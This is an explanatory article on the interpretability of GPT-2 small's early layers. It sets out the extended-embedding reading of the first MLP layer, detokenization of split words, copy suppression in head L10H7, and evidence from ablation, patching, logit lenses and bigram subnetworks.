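# The early MLP layers of GPT-2 small: extended token embeddings and the rebuilding of words

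## GPT-2 small's first layer and the terms used to describe it

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it and three larger versions on slightly over 8 million web documents, as described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Later models are far more capable, but GPT-2 small's weights are public and it is small enough to analyze in detail. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute, therefore still study it often.

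Two ideas about GPT-2 small's early layers recur in that research. The first is that the model's lookup table of word pieces only partly describes the current piece, and the first layer completes the description. The second is that the early layers combine pieces into the words and phrases they spell. Following a single word through the first layer introduces most of the terms needed to explain both ideas.

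### From text to vectors

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list of 50,257. OpenAI built the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay in parts. Radford and colleagues barred merges across kinds of character so that "dog!" and "dog?" would not take up separate places in the list, but they made an exception for spaces. A token can therefore include a leading space, so "Liber" and " Liber" are different tokens.

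Because the merges are based on frequency, the tokenizer may not split words where a linguist would. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) point out that "Libertarian" is split into "Liber" and "tarian".

The model then looks up each token in the token embedding, W_E, a table with one row of 768 numbers per token. A second table holds one row for each of the 1,024 positions that the model can handle. The starting vector at position i is the sum of the two rows:

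xᵢ = e(tᵢ) + pᵢ

With positions counted from zero, x₀ is the row for "Liber" plus the row for position 0, and x₁ is the row for "tarian" plus the row for position 1. The row for "tarian" is the same no matter what text comes before the token.

These vectors start the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses that name for the running sum of the original embedding and everything later components have added to it. Each token position has its own sum, a vector that is always 768 numbers long. Components read from this vector and add their output to it. That output stays there unless another component adds its negative.

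GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and each consists of an attention step followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network). For layer 0 the whole computation is

mᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ headₕ(i)

yᵢ = mᵢ + MLP0(i)

where h runs over the 12 attention heads and MLP0 is the MLP of layer 0.

| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38.6 million |
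| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 0.8 million |
| Attention in layer 0 | 12 heads of width 64 | 2.4 million |
| MLP0 | 768 → 3,072 → 768 | 4.7 million |
| Whole model | 12 layers | 124 million |

The OpenAI paper lists the model at 117 million parameters. Adding up the matrices gives 124 million, the figure that Kamoda and colleagues use. The token embedding makes up nearly a third of that total.

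Neither the heads nor the MLP read the stream raw. Each reads a copy that has gone through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each number by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean) / σ + β

Layer norm leaves the residual stream itself unchanged. Dividing by σ is its only nonlinear step, because σ depends on the entire vector. The rest is linear and can be folded into the weights of the next component. This lets Kamoda and colleagues study first-layer attention by multiplying matrices, without running any text through the model.

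### What attention brings

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At "tarian", a head computes a query from the stream at that position and compares it with a key computed at every position up to and including its own. Query and key are both vectors of 64 numbers, and their dot product, divided by √64 = 8, is the attention score. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one. The output of the head is a weighted sum over positions:

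headₕ(i) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · v(xⱼ) · W_O, for j ≤ i

Here v(xⱼ), the value, is a linear function of the residual stream at position j, and W_O is a matrix that maps the value back to 768 numbers. The twelve heads work independently, and the layer sums their outputs.

In our two-token text, each head at "tarian" can attend to two positions, "Liber" and "tarian" itself. The model's weights already bias some heads towards "Liber". Kamoda and colleagues computed the part of the attention score that depends only on the two tokens, pairing "tarian" with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 4, "Liber" scored highest. Head 1 instead attends mostly to the current position, so what it adds at "tarian" is mostly another function of "tarian".

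The condition j ≤ i means that a head at position i can attend only to that position and earlier ones. The stream at "Liber" therefore never receives anything from "tarian" in any layer, so if the model puts the word together at all, it does so at "tarian" or later.

### What the MLP does with it

MLP0 has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream; Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)*, a guide to rebuilding GPT-2 in code, gives the same sizes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write such a layer as a sum over neurons. With GPT-2's bias terms put back in, neuron u computes one number,

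nᵤ = GELU(wᵤ · LN(mᵢ) + bᵤ)

and the layer adds up the neurons' output vectors vᵤ, each multiplied by its neuron's number, plus a constant vector c:

MLP0(i) = Σᵤ nᵤ vᵤ + c

Each neuron has an input direction wᵤ that determines what it responds to and an output direction vᵤ that it writes when it responds. The function between them is GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative values to nearly zero.

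Every quantity in these formulas has the same position i, so at "tarian" the MLP reads only m₁. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) notes that attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Without the attention step of layer 0, MLP0 would read the row for "tarian" plus the row for position 1, and its output would be the same after "Liber" as after any other token. Any information MLP0 receives about "Liber" is therefore in the vector that the heads added to m₁.

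When the attention heads in layer 0 read the residual stream at "Liber", it holds only the token and position embeddings, so the heads can move only a rescaled, linearly transformed copy of these to "tarian". Anything MLP0 computes about "Liber" can reach "tarian" only through attention heads in layer 1 or later.

The heads put both pieces into one vector, but a sum of two pieces is not yet a representation of the pair. The MLP can produce one because it is nonlinear. In an invented example that ignores LayerNorm, a neuron has bias −3, and the "tarian" part of the stream and the part that came from "Liber" each add +2 to its input. With only one of the two present, the input is −1 and GELU gives −0.16. With both, the input is +1 and GELU gives 0.84. The neuron's output is near zero for either piece alone but not for the two together, which no purely linear step could achieve.

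### From the last layer to a prediction

After layer 11 the model applies one more LayerNorm and compares the result with every row of the token embedding. If z is the final vector at a position, the score of token t as the next token is

score(t) = e(t) · LN(z)

and the softmax turns the 50,257 scores, also called logits, into probabilities. The e(t) in this formula is the same row that the model uses to read tokens in. A model that uses one matrix for both jobs has tied embeddings, an economy that calls for some correction inside the network, since a token's row tends to score high against itself and few tokens follow themselves.

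The final vector is a sum, so if the last LayerNorm's σ is held fixed, each score is also a sum, with a separate term for every head and every MLP. MLP0's output can therefore raise or lower next-token scores directly, or serve as input to the eleven layers above. Elhage and colleagues analyse the shortest direct path, from a token's embedding straight to the scores, in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. This path can affect only bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

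### Measuring what a part contributes

The usual measure of a language model's performance is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. If the model gives "tarian" a probability of one half after "Liber", the loss at that step is 0.69. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

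Loss compares the model with the text. To compare the model with an altered copy of itself, researchers use KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree and grows as Q gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under P. An alteration that improves some predictions and worsens others may leave the average loss unchanged, but the KL divergence is still above zero. The measure works on any pair of distributions. Kamoda and colleagues apply it to attention weights to measure how far a head's pattern shifts when they subtract one term of the attention score.

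Ablation means switching off a component and measuring how the model's performance changes. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, they suspect for this reason, and instead replaced outputs with their average over a set of reference sentences. They tested sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Without ablation, GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one by about 3.6 on average. Ablating MLP0 reversed the sign of that gap. Ablating any other single MLP had little effect, but ablating the other eleven together reduced performance about as much as ablating MLP0. An ablation can therefore show that a task depends on a component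 without showing what the component contributes, and when ablating one component has little effect, others may be compensating for its loss.

Activation patching is more selective. One runs the model on two inputs, copies a chosen internal activation from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. For "Libertarian", one could change the first token, record what the heads then add at "tarian", and paste that into the original run. Any change downstream must come from those heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues patched four heads in layers 7 and 8, using the heads' outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The gap went from about 3.6 in favour of the right name to about 3.2 in favour of the wrong one.

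Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions, so that features share them. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, so it cannot give each of the 50,257 tokens a direction at right angles to all the others. A single neuron may likewise respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting neurons one at a time can mislead.

### Two claims about the early layers

The first claim, called extended embedding, is that MLP0 mainly completes the description of the current token. On this view, the row for "tarian" in W_E is an incomplete description and MLP0 adds the rest, much as a larger or better lookup table would. A token's effective embedding, written MLP0(W_E), is the vector that MLP0 produces for that token without attention to other tokens.

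The second claim is detokenization. In the version that Kamoda and colleagues examine, the early layers map tokens, which may be meaningless fragments, to representations of the words and names they spell. The claim covers attention as well as MLPs, and more than one layer. The term comes from 2022 work on another model, which split this same word into "Libert" and "arian".

One can see how they differ by splitting the output of MLP0 at "tarian" in two:

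MLP0(i) = effective embedding of tᵢ + remainder

The effective embedding depends on one token, apart from any small influence of position. The remainder is the part of the output that changes because other tokens are present. The extended embedding claim is that the effective embedding is large and that later layers use it. This claim would be doubtful if the output at "tarian" varied greatly with the preceding token. Detokenization requires the remainder, in layer 0 or soon after, to carry the identity of the word, so that the output at "tarian" is different after "Liber" than after something else. If the preceding token changed nothing, the detokenization claim would fail.

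Both descriptions can be true of the same layer, since the first term can be large while the second is small but informative. They also apply to different stretches of text. Every token, even one that stands alone, has an effective embedding. Detokenization needs at least two tokens, so it doesn't apply to a common word that is already a single token unless the word belongs to a longer unit, such as "Peter Jackson" or "sodium chloride". Kamoda and colleagues found both of these among the token pairs in the first-layer weights.

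## The first MLP layer as an extension of the token embedding

The effective embedding of a token t is MLP0's output for the token's row of W_E alone. Neuron by neuron, that is

E(t) = Σᵤ GELU(wᵤ · LN(e(t)) + bᵤ) vᵤ + c

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, defined the term while studying a single attention head in GPT-2 small. Computing E(t) for all 50,257 tokens gives a new table, MLP0(W_E), with the same shape as W_E. According to the extended embedding claim, later layers get the identity of a token mainly from this new table. The argument has three premises:

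1. GPT-2 small uses W_E both to read tokens in and to score the next token, which makes a token's row a poor starting point for predicting what follows.
2. With attention removed, MLP0's output depends only on the token.
3. Later components read MLP0's output and not W_E.

The second premise holds by construction, because the formula for E(t) contains no other token. In an ordinary run, context moves MLP0's output somewhat away from E(t), for instance through contextual neurons, which respond to the kind of text around a token. The claims that W_E is a poor input and that later components take the token's identity from MLP0 need evidence.

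### Why tied embeddings make a poor input

Imagine GPT-2 small without its twelve layers, so that the model compares the current token's row directly with the row of every candidate. Leaving out positions and the final LayerNorm,

score(b after a) = e(a) · e(b) = e(b) · e(a) = score(a after b)

McDougall and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues with showing that a model with tied embeddings and no layers cannot reproduce bigram statistics perfectly. In such a model, "Barack" would predict "Obama" exactly as strongly as "Obama" predicts "Barack", although "Barack Obama" is common in English text and "Obama Barack" is rare.

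The final LayerNorm breaks the exact equality. It divides by σ, which depends on the input token, and its learned bias adds a fixed amount to each candidate token's logit. The bias could make common tokens more likely after any input, but it can't make "Obama" likely after "Barack" in particular.

A second problem is that the direct path, on its own, mostly repeats the token it has just read. A token's score against itself is the squared length of its row, |e(a)|². Its score against another token b is |e(a)| |e(b)| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the rows, so b scores higher only if |e(b)| cos θ is greater than |e(a)|. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, an exercise about token embeddings, puts the mean cosine between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 small near 0.3. At that cosine, b's row would have to be more than three times as long as a's. In Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a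 Language Model*, which uses a vocabulary of the same size, the row for " her" scores highest against " her", followed by " hers" and " herself".

Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, studied how a six-layer relative of GPT-2 small continues a sequence like " 147 148 149". A model with separate input and output matrices could do this without attention or MLP layers if each number's input row equaled the next number's output row. Distil-GPT2 has tied embeddings, so it generally needs those layers to output anything other than the number it has just read.

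Teplica wrote "generally" because symmetric scores still allow one-way predictions when rows differ in length. Suppose token a has the row (1, 0) and token b the row (2, 1). Each scores 2 against the other, but a scores only 1 against itself and b scores 5 against itself, so b is the top prediction for both. Teplica worked out that rows which grow longer as they rotate could store whole sequences this way, but judged the effect too delicate for real models. In practice the direct path makes few one-way predictions, and in real GPT models these seem to involve very uncommon tokens and a few close variants of the same token.

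Training could in principle have settled on rows that work well as inputs and left the later layers to fix the output. More recent work on other models suggests that it tends to go the other way. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared models with tied embeddings to similar models with separate matrices. They fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other and then measured the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for each token:

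| Tied model | Untied model | Tied matrix vs. untied output matrix | Tied matrix vs. untied input matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 |

The tied matrix looks more like an output matrix in both cases. Lopardo and colleagues trace this to early training, when the shared matrix gets much larger gradients from the output end of the model than from the input end. When they scaled up the input gradients, the bias shrank. They did not measure GPT-2, and the two OLMo runs used different versions of their training data, so applying the result to GPT-2 small is an extrapolation. If it holds there, it would explain why the first layer has to add so much to the token embedding.

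Lopardo and colleagues also found that early layers contribute less effectively in tied models. They used a tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's residual stream. At the input layer, the lens's prediction differed from the final one by about 9.2 bits of KL divergence in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied version, and the gap between the models narrowed in later layers. This does not necessarily contradict the extended embedding claim, because a tuned lens measures only how close a layer is to the final prediction. A layer that improves the description of the current token may help later layers a great deal without getting any closer to predicting the next token.

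### Deleting the raw embedding

If later components relied on W_E, removing it from the residual stream should hurt the model. McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small normally through layer 0 and, as soon as MLP0 had added its output, subtracted each token's row of W_E. What remained at position i was

yᵢ − e(tᵢ) = pᵢ + Σₕ headₕ(i) + MLP0(i)

They did this on the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose by only about 0.3%. McDougall and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with first finding the effect, and they give it as their reason for extending the embedding up to MLP0 rather than to some other component.

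So the model makes little direct use of W_E as an input after layer 0. The deletion tests only this input role, since the model still uses the full matrix to score the next token. The evidence is strong because the test covers about three million positions of ordinary text rather than a special task.

Subtracting the row also removes a direct push towards repeating the current token. If removing that push improves the model's predictions, the gain could hide a small loss of useful information, and a single average can't separate the two. Some individual predictions may also have improved while others got worse. A KL divergence between the normal and altered runs would have measured how much the predictions changed.

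The subtraction also leaves the layer-0 heads' outputs in the stream. Some of these heads, such as head 1, attend mostly to the current position, so they pass on a linear copy of the token's row. Later layers can work without W_E itself, but the subtraction alone does not show that they get the token's identity from MLP0.

### MLP0 in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks

The complementary experiment is to keep W_E and remove what MLP0 adds. Wang and colleagues did roughly this when they ablated MLP0, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. They replaced MLP0's output with its average over sentences with three random names, which preserved the information that a position held a name but not which name it was. The W_E rows for "Mary" and "John" were still in the residual stream, so if the later heads could read names from W_E, they should have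 performed much better.

The ablation doesn't show which later component depended on the missing information, because it alters the residual stream that every later layer receives. When Wang and colleagues ablated the other eleven MLPs together, the gap between the two names also reversed, to −1.1, so the name information in MLP0's output isn't enough without further processing.

Wang and colleagues also measured more directly what a late head can use. The model's answer depends heavily on three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. They took the residual stream at a name just after MLP0, passed it through the matrices that determine what a name mover writes, and scored the result against the vocabulary. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average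 head. The name movers can thus copy a name from the residual stream as it stands at the end of layer 0. That stream still contained W_E alongside MLP0's output, however, so the copy score alone does not show how much each contributes.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced the source of the token information in more detail, using a different task. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and Hanna and colleagues investigated what those heads read at the token "32".

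Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends along a chosen route and leaves its other routes alone. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with "01" in place of "32". The heads' values depended mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and on three heads in layer 0. MLPs 1 to 3 each depended on the earlier MLPs and on head 1 of layer 0, except that MLP2 did not depend on MLP1. MLP0 did not depend on any of the layer-0 heads, so they concluded that it works mainly from the token embedding.

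This fits the idea that MLP0 describes the token at its own position. It is weaker evidence that MLP0 ignores context, because the two versions of the sentence differ only in the digits "32". A head that moved information about "17" to the position of "32" would move nearly the same information in both versions, so patching would barely detect it. The experiment does show that MLP0 can identify the digits at its own position without any attention head.

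The experiment also shows that later components use the output of MLPs 1, 2 and 3, not only MLP0's. When Hanna and colleagues tested a circuit that included all of these parts, it put 71.5 percentage points more probability on years after the start year than on other years, compared with 81.7 for the full model. For this task, at least, the description of "32" seems to build up over four layers.

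### Reading a late head through the effective embedding

McDougall and colleagues made the most thorough use of the effective embedding in their analysis of head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7). After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. In what they call copy suppression, L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

An attention head has two separable functions, and one can study each as a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The output-value circuit determines what the head writes once it attends to a token:

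OV = W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

From right to left, the formula takes a token's effective embedding, applies the head's combined value and output matrices (W_OV), and scores the result against every token using W_U, which is the token embedding reused at the output. Each column gives the change in all 50,257 scores when the head attends to one token, apart from LayerNorm's scaling. If L10H7 suppresses whatever token it attends to, that token's own entry should be among the lowest in its column.

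For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. By chance, that would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues then checked real text. When the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. The two results are close even though real text includes all the context that the matrix calculation leaves out.

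The least suppressed tokens were mostly function words, such as "of", "that" and "their". This is probably due more to the head than to the effective embedding. Seeing "of" once does little to make another "of" more likely, so there is not much copying to suppress.

The query-key circuit determines where the head attends:

QK = W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Here the query is the output row of a token the model is about to predict, and the key is the effective embedding of a token earlier in the text. In 95.72% of rows, the best match for a predicted token was that same token. To check whether the head was simply matching similar vectors, McDougall and colleagues also used effective embeddings as both the query and the key, and the match became much weaker.

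In W_E, the same row represents both "love appears here" and "love comes next". L10H7 has to distinguish the two because it compares a prediction with a token already in the text. The head works well with the output row on one side and MLP0's vector on the other. MLP0 therefore seems to give the model a separate vector for the token as input, which partly undoes the tying of the input and output embeddings.

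High scores in these matrices show that the effective embedding works as an input to the head, but not that the head relies on it in practice. To test this, McDougall and colleagues broke down L10H7's attention in the sentences about Mary and John. The query and the key are both sums of contributions from earlier components, so one can split an attention score into one term for each pair. They looked at why L10H7 attends more to the correct name than to the other one. The largest contributions came from two name movers on the query side and from MLP0 on the key side. This is the most direct evidence that a late head uses MLP0's output.

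### Where the effective embedding falls short

McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of L10H7's attention the effective embedding accounts for on real text. They took the 5% of predictions where the head helped the model most. For each, they picked the two earlier tokens that received the most attention, excluding the start-of-text marker. At those tokens, they kept only the part of the head's key input along the effective embedding and recomputed the attention.

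If the head used nothing but the effective embedding, its attention would hardly have changed. Instead the median change was −0.09, and in a quarter of cases the drop was at least 0.19. Average attention to these tokens was 0.21, so a typical drop removed something like two fifths of it. (This is only a rough figure, as it sets a median against a mean.)

They then tried a better substitute, the context-free residual state. They ran the model with every head restricted to the current token and the start marker, and recorded the residual stream just before L10H7. Like the effective embedding, this vector contains no information about the surrounding text, but it also includes whatever all the layers up to layer 9 do with the token alone. With this substitute, the median change shrank to −0.06.

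| What remained of the key input | Median change in attention |
|---|---|
| Part along the effective embedding | −0.09 |
| Part along the context-free residual state | −0.06 |

The improvement of 0.03 means that the model keeps adding to its representation of the single token after MLP0. Most of this presumably happens in layers 1 to 9, where each MLP can add to the representation without information from other tokens. Some of the improvement could also come from W_E and the layer-0 heads' outputs, which the context-free state contains but the effective embedding leaves out. But the deletion test makes W_E an unlikely source, and Hanna and colleagues found that MLPs 1 to 3 contribute to the representation of "32". MLP0 seems to supply the largest single part of the extended embedding, and later layers seem to refine it.

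Some of the remaining 0.06 must come from context, since in a normal run the heads in layers 0 to 9 have added information from other tokens by the time L10H7 reads the stream. Some may come from the method, which reduces a vector of 768 numbers to its component along a single direction. When McDougall and colleagues did the same to the head's queries, attention also fell in many cases. The −0.06 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the head depends on context.

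### Fewer weights than a lookup table

MLP0 is too small to store a separate correction for each token, as a lookup table could. Such a table would need 50,257 × 768 entries, the same 38.6 million as W_E. MLP0 has only 4.7 million weights, about an eighth as many, and one neuron for every 16 tokens. With W_E held fixed, it can produce only a small fraction of the possible tables, so it has to compute the corrections from features that many tokens share.

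Number tokens show how such sharing might work. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for each number from " 0" to " 361", and Teplica found patterns with a period of ten in Distil-GPT2's embeddings for them. Teplica also found a neuron in layer 1 of that model that responds much more strongly to numbers ending in 1. Separate table entries for the 37 such tokens would take 37 × 768 = 28,416 parameters, while one neuron can add the same vector to each with about 1,500 weights. This neuron is in the second block of a smaller model, so it isn't direct evidence about MLP0.

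The count is inconclusive in one respect. Because W_E and MLP0 were trained together, some token-specific information could be stored in the token's row of W_E, with MLP0 only extracting it. The rows are constrained, however, because the model also uses them to compute its output logits.

L10H7's behaviour is consistent with shared structure. In 42% of the real-text cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the token the head attended to ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed tokens. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as " prison" when the head attended to " prisons". The average cosine similarity between the two tokens was 0.52, well above the typical 0.3, and they think this explains only part of the pattern.

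Without a leading space, "Berkeley" consists of the tokens "Ber" and "keley". In one example, L10H7 responded to an earlier "keley" by suppressing " Berkeley". The head could have used context from "Ber", but it might not have needed to, because few words other than "Berkeley" contain "keley". A description of that one token could already include the whole word.

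## Whether the first MLP layer describes the current token or predicts the next

MLP0's output for "Barack" could identify the current token for later layers, as the extended embedding claim holds, or it could directly raise the score of " Obama". In the second case, the output would be an initial prediction of the next token, which later layers would correct using context. A prediction based on the current token alone is a bigram prediction, P(next token | current token).

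If MLP0 mainly describes the current token, it should give distinguishable vectors to two tokens that usually precede the same words, and most of its effect should pass through later layers that use those vectors. If it mainly predicts the next token, comparing the residual stream after layer 0 with the rows of W_E should reveal plausible next tokens, and MLP0's direct contribution to the final scores should improve the model's predictions.

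### Reading early activations with the logit lens

The simplest check is to stop the model early and treat the residual stream as if it were finished. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, called this the logit lens. For the stream y after some layer,

lens score(t) = e(t) · (y − mean) / σ

which is the model's usual scoring rule without the last LayerNorm's learned gain and bias. Most of the examples come from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per position.

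In that model the early layers almost never looked like the input. Some early guesses were sensible continuations of the current token, such as "oreceptor" after "aut", where later layers gave the correct "oregressive". According to nostalgebraist, the guesses were just as often nonsense like "Garland". The KL divergence from the final prediction dropped sharply after the first layer and then fell smoothly, so nostalgebraist suggested that GPT converts its inputs into predicted outputs almost immediately and refines them in the remaining layers.

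Commenters pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance, so a large drop in KL divergence from the output doesn't imply an equally large move away from the input. The change measured against the input was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and in a passage that used "plasma" twice, the first "plasma" stayed unusually prominent. The model later copied it correctly, so it must have kept the word's identity in some form.

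A low rank is weak evidence against the view that the layer describes the current token. The lens measures only how strongly a vector predicts "plasma" as the next token. A vector that represents "the current token is plasma" could point in a quite different direction, and with tied embeddings it probably should.

The lens can also miss predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found it unreliable. The lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and the paper warns that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained linear map, but such a map can produce predictions that the model hasn't made. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) showed that a fitted linear map can get good bigram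 predictions from the raw token embeddings, before any layer has run. A lens that can do this would also find predictions after layer 0, whether or not the model had made them.

### How Chang and Bergen search for bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen asked whether a small subset of the model's weights makes bigram predictions when every other weight is set to zero. They call such a subset a bigram subnetwork.

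To find one, they froze the trained model and gave each weight a number m of its own. A sigmoid function squashes m to a value between 0 and 1, and that value multiplies the weight. All these multipliers together form the mask M. Training adjusts only the mask, while the sigmoid gradually sharpens so that each multiplier ends up near 0 (drop the weight) or 1 (keep it). In GPT-2 small the mask covers 84,934,656 weights, which are the attention and MLP matrices of all twelve layers. The embeddings and LayerNorm parameters stay in place. The search minimizes

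Loss(M, x) = CrossEntropy(P(x), MaskedModel_M(x)) + λ · ‖M‖₁ / |M|

The first term is small when the masked model's predictions match the bigram distribution P. In the second, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers and |M| is their number, so the fraction is the share of weights kept. The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping them. At λ = 10, keeping one percent of the weights adds 0.1 to the second term, so the search will drop that percent if doing so increases the first term by less than 0.1.

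For both the subnetwork and the bigram distribution, Chang and Bergen computed the surprisal of each actual next token, which is the loss at that single step. They then took the Pearson correlation r between the two lists. An r of 1 means the surprisals rise and fall together perfectly, though the subnetwork could still be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

### What the search found in GPT-2 small

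GPT-2 small's best subnetwork reached a correlation of r = 0.979, against 0.624 for the full model, whose predictions also use context. In every GPT-2 and Pythia model tested, up to about a billion parameters, the correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million active weights. MLP0 has only 4.7 million weights, so a subnetwork of that size must include weights from other parts of the model.

A much smaller subnetwork does nearly as well. For their closer analyses, Chang and Bergen chose the sparsest subnetwork whose correlation was within 0.04 of the one they got with no pressure towards sparsity. In GPT-2 small, it has 904,866 weights, or 1.07% of those the mask covers, and reaches r = 0.952. Even if all of these weights were in MLP0, they would make up less than a fifth of that layer's weights.

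The first MLP holds the largest share of the subnetworks' active weights. Chang and Bergen show this most fully for Pythia 1B, where it was true at every stage of training they examined, and they report the same for Pythia 160M and a retrained copy of GPT-2 small. The largest share is not necessarily a majority. As training went on, the subnetworks spread into other layers and into attention, which held 17.9% of the active weights in the fully trained Pythia 1B.

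Removing the sparse subnetworks severely damaged the models. Without its subnetwork, GPT-2 large continued "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks, and the smaller models behaved similarly. Removing the same number of random weights, spread over the same parts of the model, had almost no effect on the loss.

Chang and Bergen also searched for "optimal" subnetworks, which approximate the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. Removing one of these hurt performance about as much as removing a slightly smaller bigram subnetwork. In GPT-2 small, the two kinds shared about seven times as many weights as expected by chance, but only 14.3% of the bigram subnetwork lay inside the optimal one, compared with 61.4% in Pythia 160M. So fairly different sets of weights in GPT-2 small can do similar work.

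The damage shows that these weights matter, but it doesn't favour either reading of MLP0. Removing them should ruin the output whether they compute a description of the current token that eleven later layers rely on or a first guess at the next token.

### The rotation at the first layer

Chang and Bergen then measured how far each layer's activations are from the model's input and from its output. They collected the residual stream after each layer for 128,000 tokens. For each layer, they used ridge regression (a least-squares fit that penalizes large coefficients) to find two square matrices. L_in maps the activations to the token embeddings, and L_out maps them to the final activations, just before the model scores each token in the vocabulary.

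Each matrix can stretch and rotate its input, and its eigenvalues separate the two effects. For an eigenvalue a + bi, the magnitude √(a² + b²) gives the stretch, and the angle between a + bi and the positive real axis gives the rotation. A matrix that rotates the plane by 60 degrees has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.87i, while one that only stretches has positive real eigenvalues, whose angles are zero. Chang and Bergen took the median angle over all the eigenvalues. They ignored the magnitudes because stretching a feature doesn't change its direction.

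| GPT-2 large | Median angle to input | Median angle to output |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| After layer 0 | 56.2° | 46.3° |

The angle to the input starts at zero by definition, so nearly any change would increase it. The fall in the angle to the output is more informative. One layer out of 36 removed about a third of that angle. Chang and Bergen report the same large turn at the first layer of GPT-2 small, and their bigram subnetworks reproduce it far better than random subnetworks of the same size.

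That is the best evidence for the prediction reading, but the measurement covers the whole of layer 0, including attention. After that layer the activations are still 46 degrees from the output, so most of the rotation happens later. A rotation can also be reversed exactly, so activations can move towards next-token space without losing the identity of the current token.

### The same concentration in an untrained model

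The location of these subnetworks might have nothing to do with what the model learned. When Chang and Bergen ran the same search on randomly initialized models, the largest share of active weights was also in the first MLP.

They suggest that predicting the next token may favour the first layer in any transformer, possibly because earlier layers receive larger gradients. They also argue that the subnetworks in trained models are not just chance finds, because these subnetworks match bigrams better than those in random models, reproduce the turn at the first layer, and severely impair the model when removed.

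The results for the retrained GPT-2 small make the first of these points less convincing than it sounds:

| What the prediction could use | Correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|
| Trained weights and embeddings, masked | 0.987 |
| Random weights with trained embeddings, masked | 0.974 |
| Random weights and embeddings, masked | 0.759 |
| Trained embeddings with one linear map between them | 0.921 |
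| Trained embeddings alone | 0.680 |

With trained embeddings, the search does almost as well on random weights as on trained ones, so a high correlation is not enough to show that training put a bigram predictor in MLP0. The comparison provides little evidence about how compactly the trained weights store bigrams, because searches with λ = 0 typically keep about half the weights and have a lot of freedom in which ones to keep. The embeddings alone already reach 0.680 in the table, so the baseline is well above zero.

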